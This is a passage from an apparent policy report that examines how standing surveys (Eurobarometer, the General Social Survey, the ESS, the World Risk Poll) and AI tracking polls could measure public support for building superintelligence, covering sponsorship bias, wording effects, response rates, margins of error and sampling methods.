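The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up Eurobarometer and pays for most of it. It has three series. The Standard Eurobarometer repeats general questions, such as whether people trust EU institutions, every spring and autumn. Interviewers usually question about 1,000 people per country face to face in their homes, or 500 in Luxembourg, Malta and Cyprus (Signorelli, 2012). Special Eurobarometers are long studies of one subject, also conducted in people's homes during the same waves. Flash Eurobarometers are quick telephone surveys on a topical issue. Commission services request them, according to re3data, a registry of research data.

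The support question would fit best in a Special survey. A Commission department would have to request it, and the Directorate-General for Communication would coordinate the work. *Eurobarometer 91.3*, a record kept by the German social science archive GESIS, shows this arrangement in April 2019. The justice department requested new questions on the rule of law, the communication department coordinated the survey, and the polling company Kantar Public carried it out. Other EU bodies can also pay for questions, as the European Parliament did after the 2019 elections, according to GESIS's *Eurobarometer Data Service*. A campaign group or an AI company would have to persuade an EU institution to ask the question on its behalf.

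Staff draft the Standard Eurobarometer questionnaire in English and French, and national polling institutes translate it. Kantar Public, which renamed itself Verian in 2023, spread its sampling points across each country in proportion to population. Interviewers started at a randomly drawn address, followed a set route to other homes, and at each one asked for the person aged 15 or over with the closest birthday. For the *2019 Eurobarometer on Food Safety in the EU*, which the EU's food safety agency (EFSA) commissioned, Kantar interviewed 27,655 people across 28 countries in 18 days.

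Eurobarometer results can take months to publish. The Standard survey that followed the May 2019 European elections appeared that August, while a Special survey on AI at work, with interviews in April and May 2024, appeared in February 2025.

National sample sizes would matter if every country had to meet the threshold by itself. For a result near 50%, the margin of error is about 3.1 points with 1,000 interviews and about 4.4 with 500. Luxembourg, Malta and Cyprus, which have the smaller samples, would therefore need to exceed the threshold by more than other countries to show that they had met it.

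### Eurobarometer's questions on AI

The Commission first asked Europeans about robots alone, and 70% had a positive view of them in 2012 and 64% in 2014. In 2017 it asked about "robots and artificial intelligence", and 61% had a positive view. Because the 2017 question added artificial intelligence, the fall from 70% to 61% can't be read as a change of opinion about the same thing.

The 2024 survey was about AI in the workplace. More than 60% of respondents viewed robots and AI at work positively, and 84% agreed that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. In 2017, 88% agreed with a similar statement. These high figures are unsurprising because hardly anyone favours careless management. The same is true of the Fox News poll, in which 8 in 10 American voters preferred "careful" development.

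An AI company could cite the first of the 2024 results and a regulator could cite the second, but neither result would help a certifier. Someone who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and someone who wants superintelligence next year could both like the software at the office and want careful rules for it.

### Biotechnology from 1991 to 2010

Eurobarometer has a longer record on biotechnology than on any other contested technology. The Commission ran surveys on it in 1991, 1993, 1996, 1999, 2002, 2005 and 2010. The main repeated question was whether biotechnology would improve people's way of life over the next 20 years, have no effect, or make things worse. Optimism declined during the 1990s and then recovered. In 2010, 53% expected an improvement and 20% expected things to get worse.

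In the same 2010 survey, opponents of genetically modified (GM) food outnumbered supporters by about three to one, and no country had a majority in favour. A minister who saw only the answers to the general question would have thought Europeans had accepted the technology. Answers about "AI" in general could mislead a certifier in the same way, because people may expect AI to improve their lives and still reject superintelligence.

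The wording of the general question stayed fairly stable. For years, interviewers said "biotechnology" to half the respondents and "genetic engineering" to the other half, and the second term made people less optimistic, much as the word "welfare" lowers support for spending in the American experiment. Questions about particular uses changed more. In 1991 and 1993 they were about research. From 1996 respondents judged whether applications such as GM crops were useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging, and in 2010 they agreed or disagreed with a list of statements about GM food. Analysts can therefore follow general optimism across 19 years, but have only shorter series on the uses people argued about.

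The intervals were also too long to show what had changed opinion. Between the surveys of late 1996 and late 1999, large shipments of GM soya reached Europe, scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep, and several governments said they would block new GM approvals. The 1999 survey found more opposition to GM food, but by then those governments had acted. The EU approved no new GM products between 1998 and 2004, and it introduced stricter labelling before approvals resumed. Officials cited survey results in favour of labels, but no law required a particular percentage before the freeze could end. Politicians could therefore cite the surveys only when it suited them, which a certification procedure is meant to prevent.

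A later change of format caused further confusion. In 2010, 66% of Europeans said they were worried about GM organisms in food. In the food safety agency's 2019 survey, only 27% named GM ingredients as a concern, but respondents were now picking a few concerns from a long list instead of rating each one. Some supporters of GM food presented the difference as a collapse in public worry.

### Criticism of the Commission as sponsor

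The European Commission pays for the Eurobarometer, a survey about the Commission and its policies. In *How the Eurobarometer Blurs the Line between Research and Propaganda*, Höpner and Jurczyk (2015) checked 93 Standard questionnaires from 1995 to 2010 against ten common rules of question writing, such as offering balanced answers and avoiding leading questions. They found breaches of seven rules, and every breach favoured European integration. They found no serious breaches of the other three, which concern double-barrelled questions, unclear terms and vague references to time.

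Eurobarometer included a list of statements about the EU, nearly all of them favourable, that respondents could agree or disagree with. In spring 2008 the European Commission added the statement that the EU "imposes its views" on the respondent's country. It drew 60% agreement, the most of any statement on the list, and the Commission dropped it two surveys later. In 2003, respondents were asked whether "successful enlargement" of the EU should be a priority, and 33% said yes. When the next survey used the wording "welcoming new member countries" instead, 27% said yes. Support for enlargement itself was practically the same in both surveys, so the word "successful" probably accounts for most of the 6-point difference.

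The case closest to superintelligence is a 2007 Flash survey on Galileo, a satellite navigation system that the Commission wanted to build. Asked to choose between an independent European system and reliance on American, Russian or Chinese ones, about 80% of respondents chose the European system. Interviewers then explained that Galileo needed about €2.4 billion more, the price of 400 kilometres of motorway, and 64% wanted the EU to find the money. The Commission announced that an "overwhelming majority" favoured a European system, although 60% of respondents had never heard of Galileo. If a survey offered a choice between European superintelligence and dependence on China's, most respondents would probably choose the European option too. The Commission would have an interest in the answer because it both regulates AI and promotes a European AI industry.

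The sociologist Sylke Nissen made a different kind of criticism in 2014, which Höpner and Jurczyk summarise. She pointed out that Eurobarometer interviews different people in each wave, although researchers often treat the data as if it followed the same people. She added that changes in wording and translation weaken comparisons over time and between countries. She didn't accuse the Commission of steering the results. Fresh samples don't prevent certification, because a threshold applies to the level of support, not to how individuals change their minds. Changes in wording and translation are a more serious problem, especially if each country has to meet the threshold separately.

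The Commission also decides which topics Eurobarometer leaves out. Haverland, de Ruiter and Van de Walle reviewed the topics of more than 400 Special Eurobarometers and found that the Commission tended to omit subjects on which the public might be critical of integration. Höpner and Jurczyk report from that research that none of the surveys up to 2015 dealt with immigration and border controls. If a prohibition stands until somebody shows public support, a sponsor could keep it in place indefinitely by declining to ask the support question.

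Karl-Alois Bläser, an official in the Commission's communication department, replied to Höpner and Jurczyk in 2013. He argued that a few examples from an enormous number of Eurobarometer polls were far from enough to show systematic manipulation. He also complained that some German critics were attacking the survey because they disliked European integration. The German government had already said, in answer to a parliamentary question, that it did not believe the Commission ordered manipulated polls.

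Höpner and Jurczyk answer that the errors all favour integration. If each of ten errors were equally likely to favour or harm it, the chance that all ten would favour it would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The calculation is right, but it doesn't prove intent, because it assumes that the errors are independent of one another. The same officials wrote many of the questions, and people who believe in the EU may write flattering questions without noticing. A certifier would have to reject a slanted support question whether or not the slant was deliberate. The Commission could reduce the risk of slant by letting outsiders write and test the wording before it commissioned the fieldwork.

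### Low response rates in some countries

In December 2019 the Danish newspaper *Dagbladet Information* published Eurobarometer response rates that the Commission had not made prominent. *EU Commission defends Eurobarometer methodology* (Zalan) lists them as 14% in Finland, 15% in Germany, 22% in Italy, 27% in the United Kingdom, 31% in France and Greece, 34% in Spain and 40% in Portugal. Experts the newspaper consulted thought the survey overstated support for the EU because people critical of the EU were less willing to be interviewed about it.

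The Commission replied that interviewers don't reveal at the start that they are working for an EU institution, and that it had seen no evidence that supporters of the EU were more likely to complete the survey. The first point weakens the newspaper's explanation, since people can't refuse because of a sponsor they don't know about, though they could still end the interview later. The second point is weaker, because the Commission would need to know the views of people who refused, and those are hard to collect.

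The experts wanted response rates of at least 45% to 50%. In *Eurobarometer and Euroscepticism* on erikgahner.dk, a researcher who had spoken to journalists about the story objected that a high response rate is neither sufficient nor necessary for a representative sample. He is right that no response rate guarantees accuracy, but only 14% of the Finnish sample responded, so a certifier would need other evidence that their views on superintelligence were similar to those of the other 86%.

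### How the General Social Survey works

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, runs the GSS, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, pays for most of it. Scholars decide the content. A scientific advisory board reviews the survey and helps develop new modules. Its current members nominate new members, who usually serve four years.

A face-to-face General Social Survey interview lasts at least 90 minutes. NSF's *General Social Survey Competition*, the call for bids to run the survey, allots 45 minutes to the core, 15 to questions from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), and 30 to topical modules. The core has questions NORC asks regularly, such as those on crime, race relations and public spending. The ISSP is a group of national surveys, now in 43 countries, that ask a common set of questions on a different subject each year. Topical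 modules cover new subjects or go into old ones in more depth, and most don't return in the next survey.

NORC avoids changing the wording of any question it has asked before. The rule follows a maxim of the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan, that anyone who wants to measure change should not change the measure. This would help a certification, because nobody could quietly reword the support question after a disappointing result. It would also make the question harder to fix if "superintelligence" came to mean something else.

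For each survey, NORC draws a random sample of home addresses and selects one English- or Spanish-speaking adult at each. In 2024 it drew 13,900 addresses and completed 3,309 interviews. NORC reports a response rate of 44.6%, which is higher than simple division would give because the rate is weighted. This is well above Eurobarometer's rate in Germany or Finland but below the 50% the NSF asks for. Interviews ran from April to December 2024, and the data came out in June 2025, according to NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025).

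### Adding a question to the General Social Survey

Unlike Eurobarometer, the GSS takes proposals from outside. NORC's *Call for Proposals to Add Questions to the 2026 GSS* set a deadline of 10 February 2025. Selected researchers would develop their questions with the GSS board and NORC that spring, NORC would test the questions on people in the summer, and the board would make its final choice in the autumn. Researchers could propose up to five questions at no charge, although successful proposals usually had three or fewer. The board looked for scientific quality and usefulness to many researchers, and it could require wording changes. It also welcomed split-ballot experiments, which a support question needs.

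The *Statement on Superintelligence* came out eight months after the deadline, so anyone it inspired to propose a question was too late to get one into the 2026 survey for free.

NORC expected to put the questions that won free space in GSS Next, a web survey of about 1,000 people who have already answered the main survey. It thought the questions were unlikely to appear in later years. The GSS Next attached to the 2024 survey ran from August to October 2025 and got 1,065 responses. A single survey of that size has a margin of error of at least 3 points and cannot show a trend. Sponsors can apply separately to buy space. If an AI company or an opponent of AI did so, the worry about who pays would return, although NORC and the board would still control the wording.

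The ISSP could also carry the support question. GESIS's *International Social Survey Programme* explains that the programme's general assembly elects a group of countries each year to draft the next module, which every member then translates and asks. That would put the question to people in dozens of countries, which would help if the condition requires worldwide support. But modules are repeated infrequently. The one on national identity ran in 1995, 2003 and 2013, and returned in 2024 only in combination with another module.

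The questions on AI in the 2024 GSS came from the ISSP's first module on digital societies. ISSP's *Final Source Questionnaire* (2023) describes AI as the ability of a robot or computer to perform tasks "commonly associated with humans". It asks how worried people are that machines, computer programmes and AI will take over many jobs in the next ten years, and how comfortable they would feel being operated on by a robot or riding in a driverless car. Countries could add questions about talking to an AI instead of a person and about not being able to tell the two apart. None of the questions is about whether companies should build more capable systems. If the module is repeated after a decade, as the one on national identity was, the second set of results will come in the mid-2030s.

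### Funding and changes of mode

The NSF planned a four-year award of $14 million to $16 million to cover the 2026 and 2028 surveys. The award record, NSF's *GSS*, lists $7,998,747 for September 2025 to August 2027, half the planned maximum for half the planned time. This covers the 2026 survey but ends before interviews for a 2028 survey would start if NORC kept to its usual calendar. NORC may well get the rest, since the survey's grants have been renewed for half a century. Still, a certification that relied on the 2028 GSS would depend on federal funding beyond this award, under a president who wants to encourage superintelligence.

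The way people answer has also changed. NORC interviewed nearly everyone face to face until the COVID-19 pandemic, moved the 2021 survey mainly to the web with some telephone interviews, and combined all three modes in 2022 and 2024. In both years, it offered the web survey first to a random part of the sample and an in-person interview first to the rest. The order affected the cost, but the estimates from the two groups were equivalent. According to NORC's *Welcome to the 2026 General Social Survey!*, the 2026 survey also has a web version, which people enter with a number from a letter sent to their home.

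People may answer differently when no interviewer is listening, so NORC's *What's New in 2024* warns that differences between recent and earlier surveys may come from the change in methods rather than a change in opinion. A new question about support for superintelligence has no earlier results to compare, so this change is not a problem for it, but a later change in methods could be. The experiment with the order of modes is a good model for measuring the effect of such a change.

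### The European Social Survey and the World Risk Poll

Two other standing surveys could carry the question. The European Social Survey is academic and began in 2002, and its national teams must follow strict common rules for drawing random samples. The World Risk Poll, funded by the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation and conducted by Gallup, began in 2019 and covers many countries where few other firms ask about AI.

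The World Risk Poll already has a short series on AI. In 2019, 41% of people worldwide expected AI to mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years and 30% expected it to mostly harm them. In 2021 the figures were 39% and 28%. The question described AI as machines or robots that can think and make decisions, which is similar to Monmouth's wording about computers that "think for themselves".

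| Survey | Who pays | Sample and mode | Interval | Questions on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurobarometer | European Commission and other EU bodies | About 1,000 people in most EU countries, face to face; Flash surveys by telephone | Standard twice a year, Special and Flash as requested | Robots from 2012, AI from 2017 |
| General Social Survey | NSF, with outside sponsors for some modules | 3,309 US adults in 2024, in person, online or by telephone | Two years | Jobs, robot surgery and driverless cars in the 2024 ISSP module |
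| European Social Survey | National research funders in a European consortium | Usually at least 1,500 people per country after allowing for the sample design; moving from face-to-face to web and paper | Two years | None in the fixed core |
| World Risk Poll | Lloyd's Register Foundation | About 1,000 people in most of more than 120 countries, by telephone or face to face | Two years | Help or harm over 20 years, in 2019 and 2021 |

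The European Social Survey would be a better carrier than Eurobarometer for anyone who distrusts the Commission, because academics choose its questions. It is also slower, and countries can drop out of a round if their funders don't pay. The World Risk Poll is the only one of the four that comes close to covering the world's population. But even its larger sample in India, of about 3,000 people, has to represent more than a billion, and in some countries people may hesitate to tell a stranger what they think about government policy.

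### Trend, benchmark or deciding reading

A standing survey could contribute to a certification in three ways. It could supply the trend by repeating the same question for years. It could supply a careful benchmark that the organisers use to check faster and cheaper polls. Or it could supply the deciding result, which the certifier compares with the threshold.

The GSS is best suited to be a benchmark. Suppose it found 45% support for building superintelligence while an online poll with the same question found 52% in the same months. The organisers would have reason to suspect that the online poll overstated support, and could look for the cause before anyone relied on the result. If all respondents were asked the question, a survey the size of the 2024 GSS, which had 3,309 respondents, would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points under simple random sampling, and somewhat wider after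 weighting. The GSS could also show a trend if NORC asked the question in every survey, but that would require a lasting sponsor or a place in the core questionnaire.

The GSS would be a poor source for the deciding measurement. Funding for each survey is uncertain, and the board chooses questions for their value to researchers, who have no particular need for a ruling on superintelligence. If billions of dollars depended on one GSS question, companies and campaigners would have a reason to advertise during the interviewing period, which could damage the survey for users who have nothing to do with AI.

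Standard Eurobarometer could provide an EU-wide trend, with two readings a year, if the Commission gave the question a permanent place. A Special survey could provide a deciding reading for the EU, because the Commission can order one when needed and finish the interviews within weeks. For that reading to be credible, someone other than the Commission would have to control the question and publish the results, and the low response rates in countries such as Germany would have to rise or be shown not to bias the results. A Flash survey is quicker, but the Galileo case shows that a short telephone poll on an unfamiliar subject can produce the majority its sponsor wants.

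### A two-year cycle and the pace of AI

Standing surveys are slow compared with AI development in 2026, when the leading companies have replaced their best models every few months. The GSS questionnaire on AI was finalized in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and the answers became available in June 2025. If the 2026 survey follows the same schedule, its data will appear in about June 2027. Just before then, the newest GSS answers on any subject will be between 30 and 38 months old. If the Commission publishes as quickly as it did in 2019, the newest Standard Eurobarometer should never be more than about nine months old.

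The interviewing period is also long enough for events to interrupt it. Joe Biden left the presidential race partway through the 2024 GSS, and NORC had to change its question about how people would vote. The 2026 survey was probably in the field when President Trump told the United Nations that his government would call AI "super intelligence". If the survey had included a question using that term, some people would have answered before the speech and others after it, and the published percentage would have combined answers based on two different meanings.

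It is less clear that slowness makes a survey dangerous. If a prohibition is already in place, outdated results are worrying mainly if they show support for superintelligence. If a serious accident happened after the interviews but before publication, a certifier could end the prohibition based on views people no longer held.

A long survey period can also help show whether support lasts. A majority that holds from April to December is better evidence of "strong" support than one that appears in the week after an impressive product launch. NORC could check this by comparing answers from different months, as long as it accounted for the fact that people who respond late tend to differ from those who respond promptly.

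The advantage disappears if superhuman AI follows expert-level AI within months, a possibility that Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey mentioned to respondents. In the United States, where no prohibition is in force, a company could then build superintelligence between two rounds of the GSS, and the GSS would first measure whether the public wanted it after it had been built.

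## Independent tracking polls on AI

If a company could build superintelligence between two rounds of the General Social Survey, a certifier would also need more frequent polls. Researchers have asked the public many questions about AI but have seldom repeated them. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies, yet lists a lack of high-quality tracking studies among the field's main gaps.

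Several polling series are now long enough to be useful for tracking opinion on AI. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans how they feel about AI six times since 2021. Its main funder is the Pew Charitable Trusts (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, 2026). Gallup and Bentley University survey Americans jointly, and Quinnipiac University polled them on AI in March and September 2026. The Associated Press and NORC work together through the AP-NORC Center. YouGov repeats questions on its own opt-in panel.

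In Britain, the government's technology department runs a tracker of attitudes to data and AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of both, has surveyed the public with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The Sentience Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* covers bans more extensively than the other series. The institute is a small American think tank that studies how far people extend moral concern to animals and machines.

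| Survey | An early and a recent wave | Who answers | Who pays | Repeated item nearest to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | November 2021, June 2026 | 3,488 US adults in 2026, from a randomly recruited panel | Mainly the Pew Charitable Trusts | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life |
| Bentley-Gallup | 2023, 2025 | Several thousand US adults, from a randomly recruited panel | Bentley University and Gallup | Whether AI does more harm than good |
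| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 2026, September 2026 | US adults, by telephone | Quinnipiac University | Whether AI will do more harm than good in daily life |
| AP-NORC | 2025, September 2026 | US adults, from a randomly recruited panel | Associated Press and NORC | Concern about particular effects, such as those on the environment |
| YouGov | April 2023, June 2025 | US adults, from an opt-in panel | YouGov | Concern that AI could end the human race |
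| UK government tracker | Late 2021, summer 2024 | More than 4,000 UK adults online, with a small telephone sample | UK government | Expected effect of AI on society |
| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes | Late 2022, late 2024 | About 4,000 adults, then about 3,500 | Charitable and public research money | Views on particular uses of AI and on laws to govern it |
| Sentience Institute (AIMS) | Late 2021, 2025 | Roughly 1,100 to 1,200 US adults in each wave to 2024, from online panels | Donors | A global ban on sentient AI |

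### Pew's six readings

Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. The figures below are percentages of US adults.

| Wave | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
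| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Pew has offered the same three answers in every wave, and it reverses the order of the first two for some respondents. It attaches a footnote to the 2021 result, so the five later results are safer to compare with each other. Pew surveyed its panel only online until June 2024 and has since added telephone interviews. The samples also shrank, from more than 10,000 people in each of the first three waves to 3,488 in 2026.

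A change between two waves carries the sampling error of both, so its margin of error is √(*m*₁² + *m*₂²), where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the margins of the separate waves. The same formula applies to two wordings in a split-ballot experiment. Pew reports a margin of 1.8 points for June 2026. The June 2025 wave had 5,023 respondents, so its margin was at least 1.4 points, and the margin on the difference is at least 2.3. The 2-point rise in concern over that year could therefore be chance. The margin on the change between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 is only about 2 points, so the 14-point rise in that period is too large to be chance. Concern jumped once, in the months after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

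Although the total has stayed flat, some attitudes and behavior have changed. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 are concerned, a majority for the first time. The share of all adults who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, about three times what chance could explain. Chatbot use also rose, from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). These changes did not shift the overall answers to the general question, which might also miss a change in support for superintelligence.

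### Series that moved in different directions

In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024. Each survey had more than 5,000 respondents, so the drop is much larger than chance would explain. Pew's measure of concern fell by only one point between the summers of those years. From December 2024 to June 2025, the share expecting AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% to 47% in YouGov's polling, while Pew's measure again barely changed. An advocate could therefore have chosen a series that showed worry about AI falling, holding steady or rising.

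The three results don't strictly contradict one another, because they come from different questions asked in different months. A person can feel uneasy about AI, judge that it has done little harm so far, and expect worse to come.

Polls on the same subject can produce different percentages. In September 2026, 53% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% said it would do more good. In Gallup's 2024 survey, only 13% expected more good, but Gallup offered "equal amounts" as an answer and 56% chose it. The 21-point gap is mostly due to that middle option, though the surveys were also two years apart.

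Quinnipiac describes its September figures as little changed from March, despite public warnings about rogue AI agents in the months between. It also found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That question comes closer to superintelligence, but concern about the danger doesn't show whether people would ever want superintelligence built.

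Tracking polls can also show which groups are changing their views. An Associated Press poll, which Common Dreams reported in September 2026, found that about two thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Even if each poll had included only 400 Democrats, the margin of error on that difference would be about 7 points, so the rise is probably real. About 4 in 10 Republicans were highly concerned. If support for superintelligence split by party in this way, a national majority could come almost entirely from one party, and someone would have to decide whether that counts as "strong" buy-in.

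In Britain, the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes found that the share of people who would feel more comfortable with AI if laws governed it rose from 62% in late 2022 to 72% two years later. The margin of error on the difference is about 2 points, although the first survey left out Northern Ireland. An international series would matter more for a condition that covers the whole world. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes one, in which the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Respondents were thinking of products they could already buy, so the figure has the same weakness as Eurobarometer's questions about robots at work.

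### The AIMS survey

The Sentience Institute surveyed 1,232 American adults in its first AIMS wave in late 2021, 1,169 in its second in April and May 2023, and 1,099 in its third in November and December 2024. It recruits respondents through several online panels and weights the answers to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. It pre-registers the survey and lets anyone download the data. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the institute ran another wave and a supplement in 2025, but no percentages from either seem to be public yet.

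The main survey has repeatedly measured how far respondents agree with the statement "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs". Sentience here means the capacity to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. It differs from superintelligence, since a machine might outperform every human at mathematics without feeling anything, or suffer without being very intelligent. Among people with an opinion, 58% agreed in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024.

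The better-known AIMS results on superintelligence come from a "one-time supplement" (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*), a separate set of questions that the institute put to 1,099 adults from May to July 2023. In it, 63% supported banning artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, and 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems. Campaigners still cite these figures, but they are dated because they come from the first year of public excitement about ChatGPT and the main waves did not follow them up. If the 2025 supplement used the same wording, its results would give the first comparison over time.

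The supplement also shows a problem with asking people to agree or disagree with a statement. In the institute's polling, 71% agreed with a statement supporting government regulation that slows AI development, and 37% agreed with one opposing it. These shares add up to 108%, which suggests that some people agree with whatever statement they are given. This format may therefore have overstated support for slowing AI development, and a statement in favour of building superintelligence would probably overstate support in the same way.

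Support on the sentience question rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. To allow for weighting, the institute reports an effective sample size, meaning the number of people a simple random sample would need for the same precision. This was 1,109 in 2023 and 1,023 in 2024. The margin of error is then about 4.0 points for the change from 2021 to 2023 and about 4.1 for the change from 2023 to 2024. Neither 4-point rise clearly exceeds chance, but the total rise of 8 points is twice its margin of about 4. A certifier who compared each wave only with the previous one would have recorded no clear change both times.

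The real margins are somewhat wider, because the percentages leave out people with no opinion and online panels are not random samples. In the institute's report on the second wave, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) compared 93 results with those of 2021. At the usual 5% standard, about five of the 93 comparisons would look like real changes even if nobody's opinion had moved. They therefore applied a stricter test that allows for the number of comparisons, and nine changes passed it. The rise in the perceived threat from AI was among them, but the rise in support for a sentience ban was not.

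In 2024 the institute also gave the survey to 1,510 people from Prolific, an online platform popular with academic researchers. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found that 57% of this group supported the sentience ban, compared with 66% of the regular sample. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items. The Prolific respondents were more liberal and more educated, and more of them had talked with a robot or AI (64% compared with 29%). These differences explained little of the gap in attitudes, so weighting for them would not have removed it.

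If the institute had moved the whole survey to Prolific in 2024, it would have reported a statistically significant fall in support, from 62% to 57%, even though its regular panels showed a rise. Anyone who uses a tracking poll to certify a change therefore needs to know that the pollster recruited people in the same way each time.

In the regular sample of the 2024 wave, 17% of respondents believed that sentient AI already existed, 45% believed it did not, and 38% were unsure. Some supporters of a ban on developing sentient AI apparently thought it already existed.

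### Speed without a duty to continue

Tracking polls can be quick. The AI Policy Institute interviewed its 1,007 likely voters in two days in June 2026. Pew's June interviews took a week, and it published the first results less than two months later, whereas the 2024 General Social Survey took more than a year for both steps. Independent surveys can also be slow. The Sentience Institute published its comparison of the two 2024 samples in February 2026, 14 months after the interviews ended.

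A second advantage is that nobody controls all of these polls. If Quinnipiac stopped asking about AI, Gallup, Pew and the Associated Press could continue, whereas no other survey has the reach to replace Eurobarometer when the European Commission leaves a subject out. Several pollsters also publish their questionnaires in full. The AI Policy Institute released complete results with breakdowns by group, so outsiders could see that support for a ban depended on the alternative offered.

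No pollster in the table has promised to keep polling until a decision about superintelligence is made. The Sentience Institute says it intends to run AIMS periodically, but it relies on donations. A university could lose interest in the subject, a government could close its tracker, or a sponsor could stop after a wave whose results it disliked. Outsiders would find it hard to tell that last case from a lack of money. Standing surveys face cuts too, but they usually have a grant or budget line that someone must openly decide to end.

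Pollsters can also change the wording of their questions. In 2026 Pew Research Center changed its question on ChatGPT use, and the reported share of users rose from 34% to 44%. Some of that rise may come from the new wording. This matters little in a study of technology habits, but a 10-point difference could decide whether public support for superintelligence is certified.

### When averaging helps

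Averaging several polls, as newspapers do before elections, makes sense for a certifier only if the polls measure the same thing. The average of the 68% for the Sanders and Casar bill, the 48% for a pause and Quinnipiac's 30% for stopping is about 49%, but that figure doesn't measure support for any one proposal.

When pollsters ask the same question, averaging their results helps to the extent that their errors differ. For example, one poll may reach too many graduates and another too few, so that their errors partly cancel. If *k* polls each have a typical error of *s* points, and any two of those errors have a correlation of *r*, the typical error of the average is *s* × √(1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)*r*). For five polls with a typical error of 3 points, this is 1.3 points if the errors are unrelated and 2.3 points if their correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, no number of additional polls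 of the same kind could bring the typical error below 2.1 points.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research found that national polls in the last two weeks of the 2020 campaign overstated Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump by 3.9 points on average. Most of them erred in the same direction, so adding more polls to the average made it look precise without bringing it much closer to the result. The error became clear once the votes were counted. Short of a referendum, there is no such count of support for superintelligence, so an error shared by most polls could go unnoticed for years.

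The 2023 polls on a six-month pause on some AI research are close to comparable, because AIMS and Rethink Priorities both based their questions on YouGov's. YouGov found 58% to 61% support, Rethink Priorities found 51% with softened wording, and the AIMS supplement found 69%, for an average of about 60%. All three surveyed people who had signed up to answer questions online. If these people's views on AI differ from the general public's, averaging the polls doesn't remove that bias. One poll that recruits people by post from randomly selected addresses might add more information than three more online panels.

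Averages also need rules about which polls to include. A company could shift a simple average by commissioning six favourable surveys in a month, without falsifying anything. Counting each pollster once, however many surveys it publishes, would limit this, as would including only pollsters whose recruitment and weighting methods outsiders can inspect.

### What would have to be added

None of the repeated questions described above matches the public-support condition. Pew asks about AI in daily life, Gallup and Quinnipiac ask about harm and good, and the AIMS question is about banning machines that feel. A smaller or private series may include a closer match. Among published surveys, the closest is the Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 poll. Repeating it with the same briefing would turn it into a series.

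The institute campaigns for the prohibition, so it would be an awkward choice to run that series. It summarized the poll as showing that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". This figure leaves out the roughly 11% who were content with normal business processes, which arguably describe the status quo better.

A more credible series would start with a support question already tested in interviews and split-ballot experiments. At least three pollsters with different recruitment methods would have to use identical wording and commit to a fixed number of waves, with the money already set aside.

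The first waves could run now, before any government adopts a prohibition or scientists agree that superintelligence would be safe. They would show baseline opinion and how much results differ between pollsters using the same wording. If three pollsters each interviewed the equivalent of a simple random sample of 1,500 people per wave, each could detect a change of about 3.6 percentage points between waves. Together they could detect a change of about 2.1 points, if their errors were unrelated.

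## Sampling, survey error and AI-generated answers

Few real polls are as precise as a simple random sample, and different pollsters' errors are usually related. To judge how far to trust a result, a certifier has to ask how the pollster found the respondents, how analysts adjusted for people missing from the sample and, since 2025, whether the respondents were human.

### By address, by telephone and online

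American pollsters who want a probability sample now usually start with the Postal Service's Delivery Sequence File, a nearly complete list of residential addresses. They draw addresses at random and mail each household a letter inviting one adult to take part, often with a few dollars enclosed. Someone who lives alone is twice as likely to be selected as someone who shares a home with one other adult, so analysts give the answer from the shared home twice the weight.

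Letters are slow and most households ignore them, so Pew and its competitors mainly use them to recruit panels, whose members answer many surveys online. As Pew Research Center explains in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023), the pollster knows the chance of selecting each address but not the chance that the person will join the panel or take its surveys. The people who answer are therefore only approximately a probability sample, even though the people invited are one.

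For a telephone sample, a computer generates random phone numbers within the ranges that phone companies use, and interviewers call them. This method reaches people without an internet connection. In 2000, nearly all pollsters relied on phone calls alone, according to Undark (2024), but from 2012 far fewer did, and online opt-in surveys spread.

Firms recruit opt-in samples through advertisements on social media and search engines, or through websites that offer rewards for answering surveys, rather than by drawing names from a list. Some firms keep their own panel, and others run marketplaces that pool people from many sources. For each poll, the firm sets quotas, such as a certain number of women under 30, and closes each quota when it is full. This method is fast and cheap, but anyone can sign up, including people who lie about their age or country.

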